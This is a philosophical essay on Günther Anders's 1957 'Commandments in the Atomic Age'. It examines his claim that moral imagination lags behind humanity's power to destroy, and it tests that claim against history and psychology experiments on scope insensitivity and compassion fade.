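# Günther Anders's "Commandments in the Atomic Age" and the widening of moral imagination

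## What does the 1957 text say, and how did it come about?

"Commandments in the Atomic Age" ("Gebote des Atomzeitalters") is a short essay that the philosopher Günther Anders published in July 1957 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a West German daily newspaper. He wrote it as instructions to a reader who has just woken up, covering what to think first and next, which official phrases to distrust and which objects to refuse. Anders held that people can now make things whose effects they can neither picture nor feel. He thought they therefore have to stretch their moral imagination, their capacity to picture and feel what their deeds do, until it matches what they can make.

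### How the text came about

Anders (1902–1992) was born Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. He studied philosophy under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and married a fellow student, Hannah Arendt (van Munster and Sylvest 2019, *Appetite for destruction*). In 1933 he fled the Nazis to Paris. He reached the United States in 1936 and spent fourteen years there, working at places ranging from the Office of War Information to a Hollywood costume factory. From 1950 he lived in Vienna as a writer without a university post, and later in the decade he became a leading anti-nuclear campaigner. After the news of Hiroshima, he was unable to write about it for years. In a 1982 recollection, reproduced on the blog Aphelis, he dated his first unsteady attempts to 1952 or 1953. He included an essay on the bomb in the first volume of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The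 Obsolescence of Man*), in 1956. The newspaper text followed a year later, and Anders afterwards called it his "short Code".

The text appeared during a public quarrel over nuclear weapons. West Germany had joined NATO in 1955 and was building a new army, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government was considering tactical nuclear weapons for it. On 4 April 1957 the British government conceded in a defence white paper that it could not adequately protect its people against hydrogen bombs. The German article *Der militärische Missbrauch des Atoms* (1958) quotes this passage alongside an estimate that about five such bombs would wipe out West Germany. On 5 April Adenauer played down tactical nuclear weapons in public. Eighteen West German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, responded on 12 April with the Göttingen Manifesto. They explained that a single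 tactical weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and said that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons of any kind. In May Britain began testing hydrogen bombs over the Pacific.

The English version, translated by Anders's wife, the Californian pianist Charlotte Zelka, came two years later. In June 1959 Anders began writing to Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew weather reconnaissance for the Hiroshima attack, and on 2 July he enclosed the commandments in place of a longer letter. A German edition of the correspondence came out in 1961, and *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) gave American readers the letters and the commandments together. In 1972 Carl Mitcham and Robert Mackey reprinted the commandments in their anthology *Philosophy and Technology*, which brought them to philosophers who might not have read the correspondence.

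The text was very probably first printed on 13 July 1957. Jean-Pierre Dupuy gives that date in his preface to a French edition, according to Aphelis, but a footnote by Anders in *Burning Conscience* gives 14 July. The 14th was a Sunday, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* did not launch its Sunday paper until 2001.

Readers also confuse the commandments with Anders's 1959 essay "Theses for the Atomic Age." According to *Living at the Time of the End* (2024), he published the theses because students at his two-day seminar had asked for them. They repeat much of the earlier text and improve on its treatment of fear.

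### What the reader should think and feel

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders tells readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom", because the world outside the window is no longer stable. People have always known that they will die and that others can kill them. Now someone can kill mankind as a whole, and with it the past, which nobody would be left to remember. Anna Pollmann quotes a friend's complaint, recorded in Anders's Japanese travel journal, that he had become a "particularist" who spent his life with "one nuclear idée fixe". Anders disputes the complaint's assumption that the bomb is one subject among others, because every other subject depends on there still being people to take it up.

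Anders next confesses that the possibility of the apocalypse is our own work and that we do not know what we are doing (the wording echoes Jesus's prayer on the cross). His "we" includes the people who control the weapons, since he thinks they can picture the result no better than anyone else. He does not blame them for this. He attributes it to a growing distance between what humans can make and what they can imagine, which he called the Promethean gap. Because he thinks nobody can reject a deed he has not grasped, he tells the reader to forcibly widen his "moral fantasy", as Zelka translates *moralische Phantasie*, until he can grasp what he is doing and decide whether to accept or reject it.

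Anders argues that the reader should also widen his sense of time, because distant futures are now close to us. The communist East plans them, and so already treats them as part of the space it lives in. The West does not plan them but still affects the remotest future, including the health of its grandchildren. Anders holds that people who know about such effects and act as if they did not are committing "criminal negligence", whether or not they intend the effects. The legal term suits his argument because a negligent person can be guilty without having wished any harm.

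Anders then takes a sharper tone: "don't be a coward. Have the courage to be afraid." He claims that his contemporaries live in an age of inability to fear and must force themselves to produce as much fear as the danger warrants. He dismisses as a cliché the view, popular among commentators, that they were living in an age of fear. In the "Theses" he goes further and tells people to frighten others too, varying the biblical command: "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself" (quoted in the Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024).

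This may not be good advice, because frightened people often freeze. Wayne Leys, an American writer on ethics, warned in a 1953 essay that fear of the bomb is not the beginning of wisdom (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Human Values in the Atomic Age*, 2013). The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described the public as "psychically numbed." If people have gone numb to escape a fear they could not bear, frightening them more gives them another reason to stay numb.

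In the "Theses", Anders replied by specifying the kind of fear he meant. Lebenshaus Schwäbische Alb (2009), a German peace group, quotes the passage. The fear must be fearless, meaning free of any fear of people who mock the frightened as cowards. It must be enlivening, so that it drives people into the streets and not into the corners of their rooms. It must also be loving, afraid *for* the world and not only *of* what might happen to us. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that all fear is useless. It is a weaker answer to the point about numbness, because Anders doesn't explain how to produce this fear and avoid the other kind, and a campaigner who frightens his neighbour cannot choose which kind the neighbour will feel. Anders and Lifton are close on the facts, since an inability to fear is similar to numbness.

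Fear can move people only if they believe the matter is theirs to act on, and the next commandment addresses that belief. Among the many reasons people lack this fear, Anders singles out what he calls the "competence-craze". The division of labour has taught people that every problem belongs to some department, and that the bomb belongs to the politicians and the military. Others first think they are not permitted to meddle with it, then that they don't have to, and then that they don't need to. They stop being afraid because somebody else is dealing with it. Anders wants the reader to tell himself instead, "It is our business." He argues that no one is more competent than anyone else where the end of the world is at stake, because all human beings are equally incompetent, and he therefore refuses to recognise any "Clerics of the Apocalypse".

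"Equally incompetent" is false if taken literally. The Göttingen scientists knew far more about blast and radioactivity than most of their readers, which is why they made a stir. Anders told Eatherly in July 1959 that he was in touch with some of them, and praised their courage in informing the public. But the eighteen also wrote that they did not feel competent to propose policies for the great powers, yet spoke out anyway. I don't think this was inconsistent, and Anders need not think so either.

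Some people know more than others about what a weapon does, but this gives them no special right to decide whether mankind should run the risk.

### What the bomb is not

The next commandments are about words. Anders thinks every category misdescribes the bomb, so he borrows the method of negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not. He argues that the bomb is not a weapon, because a weapon is a means, and a means disappears into its end as a road does into its destination. The bomb's effect would be greater than any end, and would destroy that end along with the world in which people had ends at all. He concludes that nobody may manufacture the bomb like toothpaste or a refrigerator, without asking everyone else.

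This fits an all-out thermonuclear war but not Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the American government used two bombs for an end, victory over Japan, that survived their use. A defender of deterrence can also reply that the bomb serves its purpose as a threat, and that everyone's ends survive as long as the threat succeeds. Anders anticipates this reply and answers that nobody has ever made an article whose whole use consists in not being used; at best, some articles sometimes went unused because the threat was enough.

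Anders concedes a good deal with that last remark, because defenders of deterrence also rely on the threat being enough. The American strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must from then on be to avert wars. Even the Göttingen scientists granted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace. But Anders is right that an arsenal its owners could never fire would deter nobody, so they have to build it and train people for actual use, and can only hope not to use it. Nor do the decades without nuclear war prove that deterrence works. John Hersey, the author of *Hiroshima*, gave more of the credit to the memory of what happened there, in a remark quoted in the Foreign Policy Association's *Remembering Hiroshima* (2011), and no one can rerun the Cold War to test either explanation. The better argument against relying on deterrence is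 the one in the Göttingen Manifesto, that it is unreliable in the long run and deadly if it fails, which one can accept without any theory of what counts as a means.

Anders also objects to cheerful names (he cites a hydrogen bomb test called "Operation Grandpa") and tells his readers to sabotage every discussion that treats the bomb purely as a matter of tactics. He says politics now happens inside the atomic situation, so it is a mistake to treat the bomb as just another political tool. This is poor practical advice, because governments that want a test ban have to bargain over inspections and numbers, and much of that bargaining is tactical.

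Anders also wants people to stop calling bomb tests "experiments." For him, an experiment stays within a laboratory. The people who test bombs mostly want to find out how far the blast and fallout can reach, so a successful test is not an experiment by his definition. Its results become part of history. He mentions the health of future generations and the contaminated Japanese fishermen, whose boat had sailed into the fallout of an American test in 1954. He is unimpressed by talk of "clean" bombs, since dirty ones would be held in reserve in a war. He concludes that it is an illusion to think the decision to use the bomb still lies ahead. His definition is too narrow, since scientists do run experiments outdoors, but he is right to object that people bear the results without having agreed to take part. That objection applied less after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain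 agreed to test only underground, which contained some of the effects.

### Maxims of things

Anders says all these rules come down to one: have and use only those things whose built-in maxims could become your own maxims, and so the maxims of a general law. He is rewriting Immanuel Kant, who told people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a universal law. For Kant, a maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back". To test it, the person imagines a world where everyone acts that way. Nobody there would believe such a promise, so nobody could get money by making one, and the maxim fails.

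Anders keeps Kant's test but applies it to instruments instead of the agent's own principle. His reader must ask how using an instrument treats people, whatever the user intends, and must ask this about things he merely owns as well as things he uses. The example is a high official in the atomic field. If he searches his conscience in the old way, he will find nothing particularly evil; perhaps his principle is to preserve the peace, which passes Kant's test. If he looks at his instruments, he finds that using them would kill everyone in reach and harm some people not yet born. Anders calls this way of treating people "herostratic", after Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to become famous. Nobody could will it as a general law, because following it would soon kill everyone.

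Anders's rule does not depend on the claim that things have maxims, which a Kantian will reject because a maxim is a principle that someone adopts. Anders himself admits that the phrase sounds provocative and adds "so to speak". The design of an instrument largely determines what will happen to people when someone uses it. A user who knows this and goes ahead has made those effects part of his own policy, so an honest statement of his maxim has to include them. The official therefore has to test the maxim "I will preserve the peace by standing ready to burn cities", rather than just "I will preserve the peace".

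Put this way, the rule departs less from Kant than Anders suggests, but it does close the familiar loophole of passing the test by describing one's conduct kindly. It works best for things that have few uses. A kitchen knife can be used to treat people in many ways, so the user's intention matters about as much as Kant thought. Anders later became less careful with the metaphor. Dries and Walker (2023) report in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* that, in the essays he collected in 1972, he called artefacts "pseudo-persons" with mute principles of their own. The Kantian objection is stronger against this version.

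### After disarmament

The last commandment warns against feeling relieved if campaigners get all nuclear tests stopped. The stockpiles would remain, and a government might have stopped testing only because it already had enough bombs to make mankind "deader than dead". Even if production stopped too and every existing bomb were scrapped, Anders says, people would still "have" the bomb because they would know how to make it. In an age of mechanical reproduction, he argues, the blueprint is what counts, and blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's ideas, the eternal patterns of which physical things are copies.

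Anders plays down what disarmament would achieve. Turning a blueprint into a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, factories and trained people. A world in which that takes months or years is a good deal safer than one in which missiles stand ready. Anders calls this gain "hardly more than a respite", but a respite that long leaves time to notice and object. He is right on the main point, since no treaty can make people forget how to build a bomb.

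This creates a problem for the rule about things, which told the reader to *have* only what passes the test, because mankind cannot help having the bomb. Anders sees this and shifts the demand from having to using. The goal is never to use the bomb, "although there will be no day on which we couldn't use it". Only acts that people repeat daily can secure that goal, which explains why he addresses them every morning.

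In the essay, Anders hopes to saturate "the soul of mankind" with this resolve. He was more modest in a private letter three weeks after sending the text, writing that one has to reckon with real creatures, not ideal ones. Most people who refrain from killing an irritating neighbour, he argued in the letter, which is included in his book with Eatherly, do so because they fear breaking a taboo and becoming outcasts. He wanted to build an equally strong taboo around the bomb, so that even people without imagination would behave as if they had some.

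## Why does Anders think imagination falls behind what people make?

Anders wanted a taboo that would work on people without imagination because he thought nobody has enough imagination where the bomb is concerned. He gives his reasons in a long essay in the 1956 book, *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* ("On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse-Blindness"). Apocalypse-blindness is his term for people's inability to take in the possible end of humanity even when they know the facts. He traces it mainly to the Promethean gap, which he considers part of human nature, and secondarily to causes in modern history, above all the way people now work.

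### The gap

Anders starts from the human faculties of making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility. Each has its own limit, beyond which it stops working or stops registering any increase. People can plan the destruction of a city and carry it out with the weapons they have built. When they try to picture the result, they get only a dim image of smoke, blood and rubble. Their capacity to feel the destruction or take responsibility for it is much smaller still.

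Anders illustrates this gap with numbers. He says we can easily kill tens of thousands of people, but can picture at most perhaps ten dead and mourn or repent only one. Fear is limited in the same way, since a person can fear his own death but cannot share the mortal fear of even ten others. Anders did not measure any of this, and his argument does not depend on the exact figures.

The faculties also differ in how far they can stretch. Making and thinking can expand at will, imagining much less, and feeling seems almost rigid by comparison. Weapons and plans therefore change quickly, while feelings change so slowly that people have taken emotional life for a constant of nature. Anders calls the gap "Promethean" after Prometheus, who stole fire for mankind in Greek myth, because its basic form is the distance between what people make and everything else they can do.

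Anders doesn't think the gap is a defect in itself. The faculties have different jobs, and it would probably be a biological disadvantage if they all had the same capacity. The trouble starts when the differences grow so large that the faculties no longer deal with the same object. In older moral conflicts, such as duty against inclination, a person at least felt the pull of both sides. Anders says this struggle has stopped and everything now seems peaceful. He gives the example of the extermination camp employee who was also a good family man, and whose two lives never conflicted.

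Anders expects someone to object that this is just the old difference between abstraction, which covers many cases by ignoring their details, and perception, which takes in only the concrete thing in front of it. He admits a connection but replies that destroying a city is not an act of abstraction, and that picturing the destroyed city, which we fail to do, is not an act of perception.

This is correct but a little hasty. A bombing staff works with maps, tonnages and casualty estimates, which let it destroy what none of its members can picture. So the old difference between what people can calculate and what they can picture explains a good part of the gap. This does little to weaken Anders's argument, because he never said that the limits of imagination were new. The change is that people can now act on a scale on which they could once only calculate.

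### Knowing and comprehending

Anders finds the same gap between knowing and comprehending. We know what a nuclear war would do, he writes, but we "only" know it, and such knowledge is closer to ignorance than to comprehension. He suspects that people call out "I know, I know!" so that they won't have to know any more. He thinks the commander-in-chief comprehends as little as the infantryman, and he therefore denies that anyone is competent to decide about the end of the world.

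Part of his explanation is that people take in only what they can do something about. He follows the German proverb "What I don't know doesn't bother me" with his own version, "What I can't do doesn't concern me." He says thousands of Germans probably did know about the installations for mass killing but did not take it in, because doing anything about it was out of the question from the start. They went on living as if they didn't know, and he thinks we do the same with the bomb.

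The distinction is familiar from ordinary life. A smoker can recite the risks for years before a diagnosis makes him grasp them. But an explanation based on this distinction can easily become circular. If the only sign that people fail to comprehend the bomb is that they do nothing about it, their failure to comprehend cannot also explain why they do nothing. Anders needs a separate sign of comprehension. One candidate, which psychologists have since tested, is whether people's feelings change with the number of victims.

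### From the gap to killing

The gap would matter less if feelings had no effect on what people do. Anders thinks they have a large effect, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human faculties have separate limits, and those of imagination and feeling are low and hardly stretch.
2. Imagination and feeling are what hold people back from killing.
3. So the larger the deed, the weaker the hindrance.

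The 1956 essay concludes that our inhibitions, fears, care and remorse shrink in proportion as our deeds grow. Anders's premises do not support a claim that strong. Suppose that a person's reluctance to kill reaches its maximum at one death and stays there as the number of victims grows. For *n* victims, his reluctance per victim is 1/*n* of what it was for one. But his total reluctance is the same for ten thousand victims as for one, and most people are extremely reluctant to kill one person.

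A ceiling on feeling therefore explains why the hindrance stops growing, but not why it should disappear. To explain that, Anders must also claim either that feeling falls as the numbers rise, or that something prevents people's reluctance to kill even one person from arising. His account of modern work supports the second claim.

### Mediality

Anders gives two historical causes of apocalypse-blindness. One is the belief in progress, which matters less to his argument about killing. He says that people who for generations expected history to keep improving lost the ability to expect a bad end, and that those who have since given up the belief still have the attitude. Christians who feared the Last Judgement were better prepared, because they were used to feeling fear on roughly the scale an apocalypse warrants.

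The other cause is mediality, Anders's word for taking part in an organised process without setting or seeing its purpose. Most work now means fitting into a large organisation, where the worker is neither simply active nor simply passive. Conscientiousness replaces his conscience, so he takes pride in doing his part well and regards the purpose as none of his business. Work counts as moral whatever it produces, so nobody thinks that helping to make poison gas or a hydrogen bomb morally taints the people who do it. Anders says an office worker who resigned because the firm's product was immoral would, at best, be thought a fool.

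Anders's evidence comes from the trials for crimes against humanity, where defendants were often hurt or indignant that anyone held them personally responsible. He thinks many of them had behaved in the camps much as they had learned to behave at work, and so believed they had only done a job rather than "acted." Anders does not excuse them, and he remarks that only chance kept him from being one of their victims. He worries that the same way of working survived the war and exists everywhere.

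He then connects mediality to the bomb. People who are used to being carried along assume that things will go on. Their work never reaches an end of its own but stops when the siren sounds, so they have no real relation to the future and cannot conceive of the future ending. They are also used to thinking of every product as morally neutral, so they find it silly to claim that there is one nobody may make.

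The part about the future is unconvincing. Factory workers take out life insurance and save for their children. Anders answers that their work is still repetitive, but that does not show that they cannot think ahead. He also overstates how completely work silences conscience. The Göttingen scientists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons a year after his book appeared, and few people thought them fools, although famous professors could refuse more safely than a fitter, who would have lost his job.

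But mediality does supply the missing step in the argument about killing. If a thousand people each contribute a small part to a bombing raid, none of them has to face the thought of killing even one person, so the ordinary reluctance to kill never arises.

### What else holds people back

The weakest premise is that imagination and feeling hold people back from killing. Feeling often fails to stop them even at close range, where nobody has to imagine anything. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen out of nearly five hundred accepted at once. Many of the others were sick or distressed afterwards, and most of them went on killing. Anders's theory does little to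 explain their behavior because it is about distance and scale.

People also refrain from killing for reasons that have little to do with what they can picture. They face legal punishment if they kill. Military rules forbid an officer to fire a nuclear weapon without orders, and since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with locks that open only with a code. There is also a strong taboo on using nuclear weapons, the kind of restraint Anders himself hoped to build. If anything, these restraints get stronger as the deed gets larger, since governments guard a hydrogen bomb far more closely than a rifle.

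Anders has two good answers. The first is that somebody has to want the rules. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, President Harry Truman told his cabinet that there would be no more atomic bombing without his express order. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids." Truman's feeling about a very large number of deaths, though late and incomplete, helped produce a rule that later officers could follow without feeling anything. The second answer is that under command rules, the discipline that stops a crew from launching without an order also makes it launch when the order comes, which is another example of mediality.

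So the premise is true only in a weaker form. Feeling is one restraint among several, and it matters most in the few people who make the rules or give the orders. Larger deeds therefore meet less resistance from feeling than their size warrants, but this doesn't show that they meet less resistance overall.

### Two airmen

As proof that the faculties of making and imagining have separated, Anders tells a story about a bomber pilot. After the pilot returned, an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about during the flight. He answered that he could not get his mind off the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders does not name the pilot or the raid, and he says it does not matter whether the answer was cynical or naive.

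It matters whether the man's answer was naive or cynical. A naive answer would suggest that he could not take in what he was doing, while a cynical one could come from someone who understood it and did not want to discuss it with a reporter. People also think about bills at funerals, so a mundane thought does not show that he failed to grasp what he was doing. The story illustrates the gap between what people make and what they can imagine, but it is weak evidence for that gap.

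Claude Eatherly, the weather pilot with whom Anders corresponded, looks like the opposite case. He reported that conditions over Hiroshima were good enough for bombing, and was well on his way back when the bomb fell. After the war he forged cheques, broke into post offices and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital. Newspapers presented him as a hero whom guilt had driven mad. Anders accepted that Eatherly felt guilty, and thought he committed the crimes to get the punishment that nobody would give him for Hiroshima. He called Eatherly "guiltlessly guilty" because others had used him like a screw in a machine. Anders also told Eatherly that nobody could repent of so many deaths, and took his failure to get over them as a sign that he was still trying to.

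The American journalist William Bradford Huie challenged this account in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). After interviewing Eatherly and going through his records, Huie concluded that the guilt was largely a legend that reporters had started and peace campaigners had spread. He wrote that Eatherly had left the air force after cheating in an examination, and he found no record of remorse over Hiroshima until newspapers took an interest in Eatherly in the late 1950s. Ronnie Dugger, a Texan journalist, was more sympathetic in *Dark Star* (1967) and took the remorse seriously, though he too wrote that Eatherly had many other troubles.

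If Huie was right, Anders lost his best example of a man whose feelings had begun to catch up with his deed. The theory of the gap would survive, since it predicts that such men will be rare. But the theory is hard to test with single lives. Anders could count both the pilot who felt nothing and the overwhelmed Eatherly as evidence for it, because even Eatherly did not feel enough. Eatherly's guilt, if he felt any, came after the bombing, so it held nobody back. The case does illustrate mediality fairly well, since his whole part in the destruction of a city was to report on the cloud cover.

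### What the experiments found

Experiments with many people are a better test. Psychologists and economists have found *scope insensitivity*, meaning that concern or willingness to pay hardly rises with the number of those affected. In a well-known example, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They asked what people would pay to have oil ponds covered so that migrating waterfowl would not land in them and die. Three groups of 281 to 288 people each read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, a rise of a tenth for a hundred times as many birds, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

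Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and stood to gain if such surveys proved useless for calculating damages, although the researchers say the company did not influence the design. A more serious problem is that the questionnaire also gave the number of birds as a share of the whole population. Even 200,000 was only about 2 per cent, so people may reasonably have read all three versions as "a few". Each person also saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with.

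This is evidence for a ceiling. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) tested for an actual fall. Swedish students saw the names and photographs of needy children and could give them money. The table gives the mean donation in Swedish crowns.

| Experiment | Students | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | 208 | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
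| Real money | 168 | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real money, every student saw all group sizes | 107 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical money, unrelated children | 131 in all | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Hypothetical money, children of one family | (same experiment) | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

The falls are much smaller with real money, and the difference of three crowns between one child and two would miss the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. Pleasant feelings fell as the number of children rose, both in the students' own ratings and in the activity of the muscle used in smiling. Unpleasant feelings did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. Anders was writing about fear, grief and remorse, which are all unpleasant, so compassion fade is not the shrinking he described. But the rise in unpleasant feelings was small. In the last experiment they went from 2.0 for one child to 2.4 for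 eight unrelated children, on a scale from 0 to 5, which is close to what he meant by "almost rigid".

In another experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a toxic leak. One carried equal chances of 60 deaths and 40 deaths. The other carried equal chances of 150 deaths and none, and about half the students chose it. When the researchers replaced "none" with the death of one named engineer, whose portrait they showed, only 34 per cent chose it, although the expected number of deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5. The large effect of showing one person fits Anders's view that we can feel for about one person.

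Later research has cast doubt on whether a single face moves people more than statistics do. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people gave more than twice as much to one named girl as to a cause described in statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the study with hypothetical donations in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no difference. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists the attempt as failed, with an effect of 0.000. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had combined 41 results and found only a weak effect, a correlation of .05. When Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to about .002.

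In an Israeli experiment, people gave more to one identified sick child than to a group of eight. This result also failed to replicate in 2019, when 1,835 Americans offered about the same for one child as for eight. Many offered the full $5 the researchers allowed, which may have hidden a difference.

These failures count against the idea that people care *more* about one victim than about many, but Anders needs only the claim that people do not care much more about many than about one. People who offer the same amount for eight children as for one are still insensitive to scope.

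All the donation studies are about helping strangers, though, and a person who gives no more for eight children than for one may still be far more reluctant to kill eight than to kill one. In a 2017 study closer to Anders's subject, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would end a war and save 20,000 American soldiers. Roughly 60 per cent approved, whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or two million. This is strong evidence for a ceiling, and it weakens the case for relying on the public to uphold the nuclear taboo, but approving of a strike in a survey is very different from carrying one out.

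These studies also cannot show that the gap has grown, because nobody ran such experiments in 1800. Anders's claim that it has grown depends on assuming that feeling barely changed while weapons improved. Feeling has probably changed more than he allowed, as the campaigns against slavery and the growth of famine relief suggest. But the largest hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima nine years earlier, and sympathy surely did not grow nearly that fast.

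## Can moral imagination be widened at will?

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders orders his readers to widen their imagination but hardly tells them how. The nearest he comes to a method is telling them to repeat the sentence "We humans are smaller than ourselves," let it terrify them, and then break through the limit it describes. He had gone a little further in his 1956 essay on apocalypse-blindness, where he called the training of moral imagination the decisive moral task of the time and proposed *moralische Streckübungen* (moral stretching exercises), in which people try to imagine and feel more than they are used to.

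### The stretching exercises

An exercise begins when someone chooses an object he has so far neither imagined nor felt and recites it to himself, trying to rouse his unwilling imagination and lazy feelings. Anders's verb for this is *vorsagen*, which Germans also use when a pupil whispers the answer to a classmate. Anders contrasts the exercise with conscience, whose call a person hears. In the exercise, the person himself calls across the Promethean gap to his lagging faculties, as if they were people who may first have to grow ears.

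Anders stops here and gives no concrete instructions. He says that nobody can describe what happens next, when people awaken their imagination and feeling and try to make them equal to their object, and that all that counts is actually trying.

Anders gives up on instructions too quickly. His word for the practice, *Exerzitium*, is also the German name for the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who wrote detailed instructions in the sixteenth century. His meditation on hell goes through the senses one by one, and the person imagines seeing the fires, hearing the wailing and smelling the smoke. Anyone could write something similar for a burning city, but the number of dead would make it difficult to carry out. Someone who spent an hour a day on the exercise and gave each of 100,000 dead one minute would need about four and a half years, and by the end would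 hardly still be grieving for the first.

Anders admits that widening the moral imagination may be impossible. If feeling is as rigid as it seems, he writes, the situation is hopeless. But he thinks a moralist cannot simply accept that it is rigid, because that belief may come from laziness or an untested theory of feeling, and only a real attempt can settle the matter. This is a good reason to try, but it does not give us much of a test. A person who fails may not have tried hard enough, and if nobody can describe success, other people cannot confirm it.

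He also concedes that his demand is violent. It resembles the "human engineering" he attacks earlier in the same book, in which people are pushed past their limits to fit them to machines. He replies that the attacker's weapons determine the defender's, and that his purpose is the opposite. Human engineers want people to conform to their devices, while Anders wants people to catch up with their devices so that they can haul them back. The German verb *einholen* has both senses, to catch up with something and to haul it in, like a rope.

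The pun on catching up and hauling back does not show that one leads to the other. Someone might widen his imagination until he could bear the thought of a hundred million dead, and then plan for it calmly. Therapists who treat phobias have patients repeatedly imagine the thing they fear, because the fear usually weakens when nothing happens. A reader who recites the end of the world every morning and then has an ordinary day is doing something quite similar. The daily repetition that Anders wants to produce fear could easily weaken it instead.

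Anders's last worry is that all this sounds like mysticism. He doesn't mind the comparison if "mysticism" means techniques by which people change themselves to reach something otherwise closed to them. But the mystic tries to reach something beyond the world, while people built the bomb themselves and have it at their disposal. Only their imagination and feeling fail to reach it. This is a fair reply, and it explains why he thinks the task is a moral one for everybody rather than a private religious quest.

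### Music and the history of feelings

In an appendix on the plasticity of feelings, Anders offers evidence that our capacity to feel is not fixed. He starts with an ordinary German phrase, *sich auf etwas gefasst machen*, which means to brace oneself for something. People who brace themselves for a blow are preparing to take in an event too large for them, so they must already know how to stretch that capacity a little, even if they can't say what they are doing.

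His main argument is that human beings have no fixed nature. Every society has to invent its own way of living, which lasts only if people's feelings come to fit it. This usually happens through habit. Anders thinks each new religion was a revolution in what people felt, and he finds it absurd to suppose that Berlioz felt the same as Palestrina and merely wrote different music. He says nobody would have known the feeling peculiar to Giorgione's paintings without the paintings. He complains that historians have neglected these changes in feeling, but he overlooks Norbert Elias, who in 1939 had traced how Europeans' sense of shame and disgust changed from the Middle Ages onwards.

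The history counts against the idea that feelings never change, but most of these changes took generations, and nobody willed them. Anders's clearest case of a fast and deliberate change is Nazi propaganda, which he describes as the production of feelings on a colossal scale. That example shows that a party with the power of a state can change other people's feelings, but not that a person can enlarge his own. The propagandists were also mostly teaching people to feel for fewer others.

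A new feeling differs from a larger one, so Anders also needs an example of enlargement. He chooses a symphony by Anton Bruckner, the nineteenth-century Austrian composer of very long and massive works. He says the music is so broad that the everyday world disappears beside it. It fills listeners as they follow it, and they take in more than they could have unaided, sometimes almost more than they can bear. Since a human being composed it, the symphony is a human-made device that extends what people can feel. Anders adds that the enlargement is not passive, like the swelling of a balloon, and lasts only as long as listeners follow the music.

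This describes listening to Bruckner well, but Anders needs more, because a listener can feel something vast without grasping anything about the deaths he may cause. Hitler, for example, revered Bruckner and in 1937 unveiled a bust of him in the Walhalla, a German hall of fame near Regensburg. Anders's own theory of music makes the problem worse, because he argues that works of art produce feelings that could not exist without them. If so, the feeling a symphony produces is specific to that symphony, and there is no reason to expect the listener to carry it over to a bomb.

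The example works better as an argument for making other devices. If a composer can enlarge feeling, a writer or film-maker might do the same for feeling about nuclear war specifically. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He added that his government must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The film made him feel the horror of nuclear war, as Anders wanted people to, but he drew a conclusion about deterrence that Anders would have rejected.

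### Do people hold the feeling back?

Anders mostly writes as if people are unable to feel enough. But they may be able to feel more and stop themselves because the feeling would be painful or demand too much of them. His remark about people who call out "I know, I know!" shows that he half suspects this. The difference matters a great deal for the exercises, because people may be able to stop holding back even if they cannot create a capacity they don't have.

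Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, tested this explanation for compassion fade, the tendency to feel less for several victims than for one. In their first experiment, 120 American students read about either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. Half the students expected to be asked later how much they would donate. Those who did not expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected it felt slightly less for eight, although this drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two patterns was significant, which suggests that the prospect of donating reduces compassion.

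The second experiment had only 60 students, who moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. Only students who were good at controlling their emotions felt less upset as the number of children rose. In the third, with 112 students, Cameron and Payne told some to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The detached group was less upset about eight children than about one. In the other group, the number of children made no significant difference.

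The instruction to feel is the closest thing in this research to a stretching exercise, and its effect was modest. It stopped students from feeling less for eight children than for one, but it did not make them feel more for the eight, as Anders wants people to do. Among students who saw eight children, those who let themselves feel were not significantly more upset than those who stayed detached.

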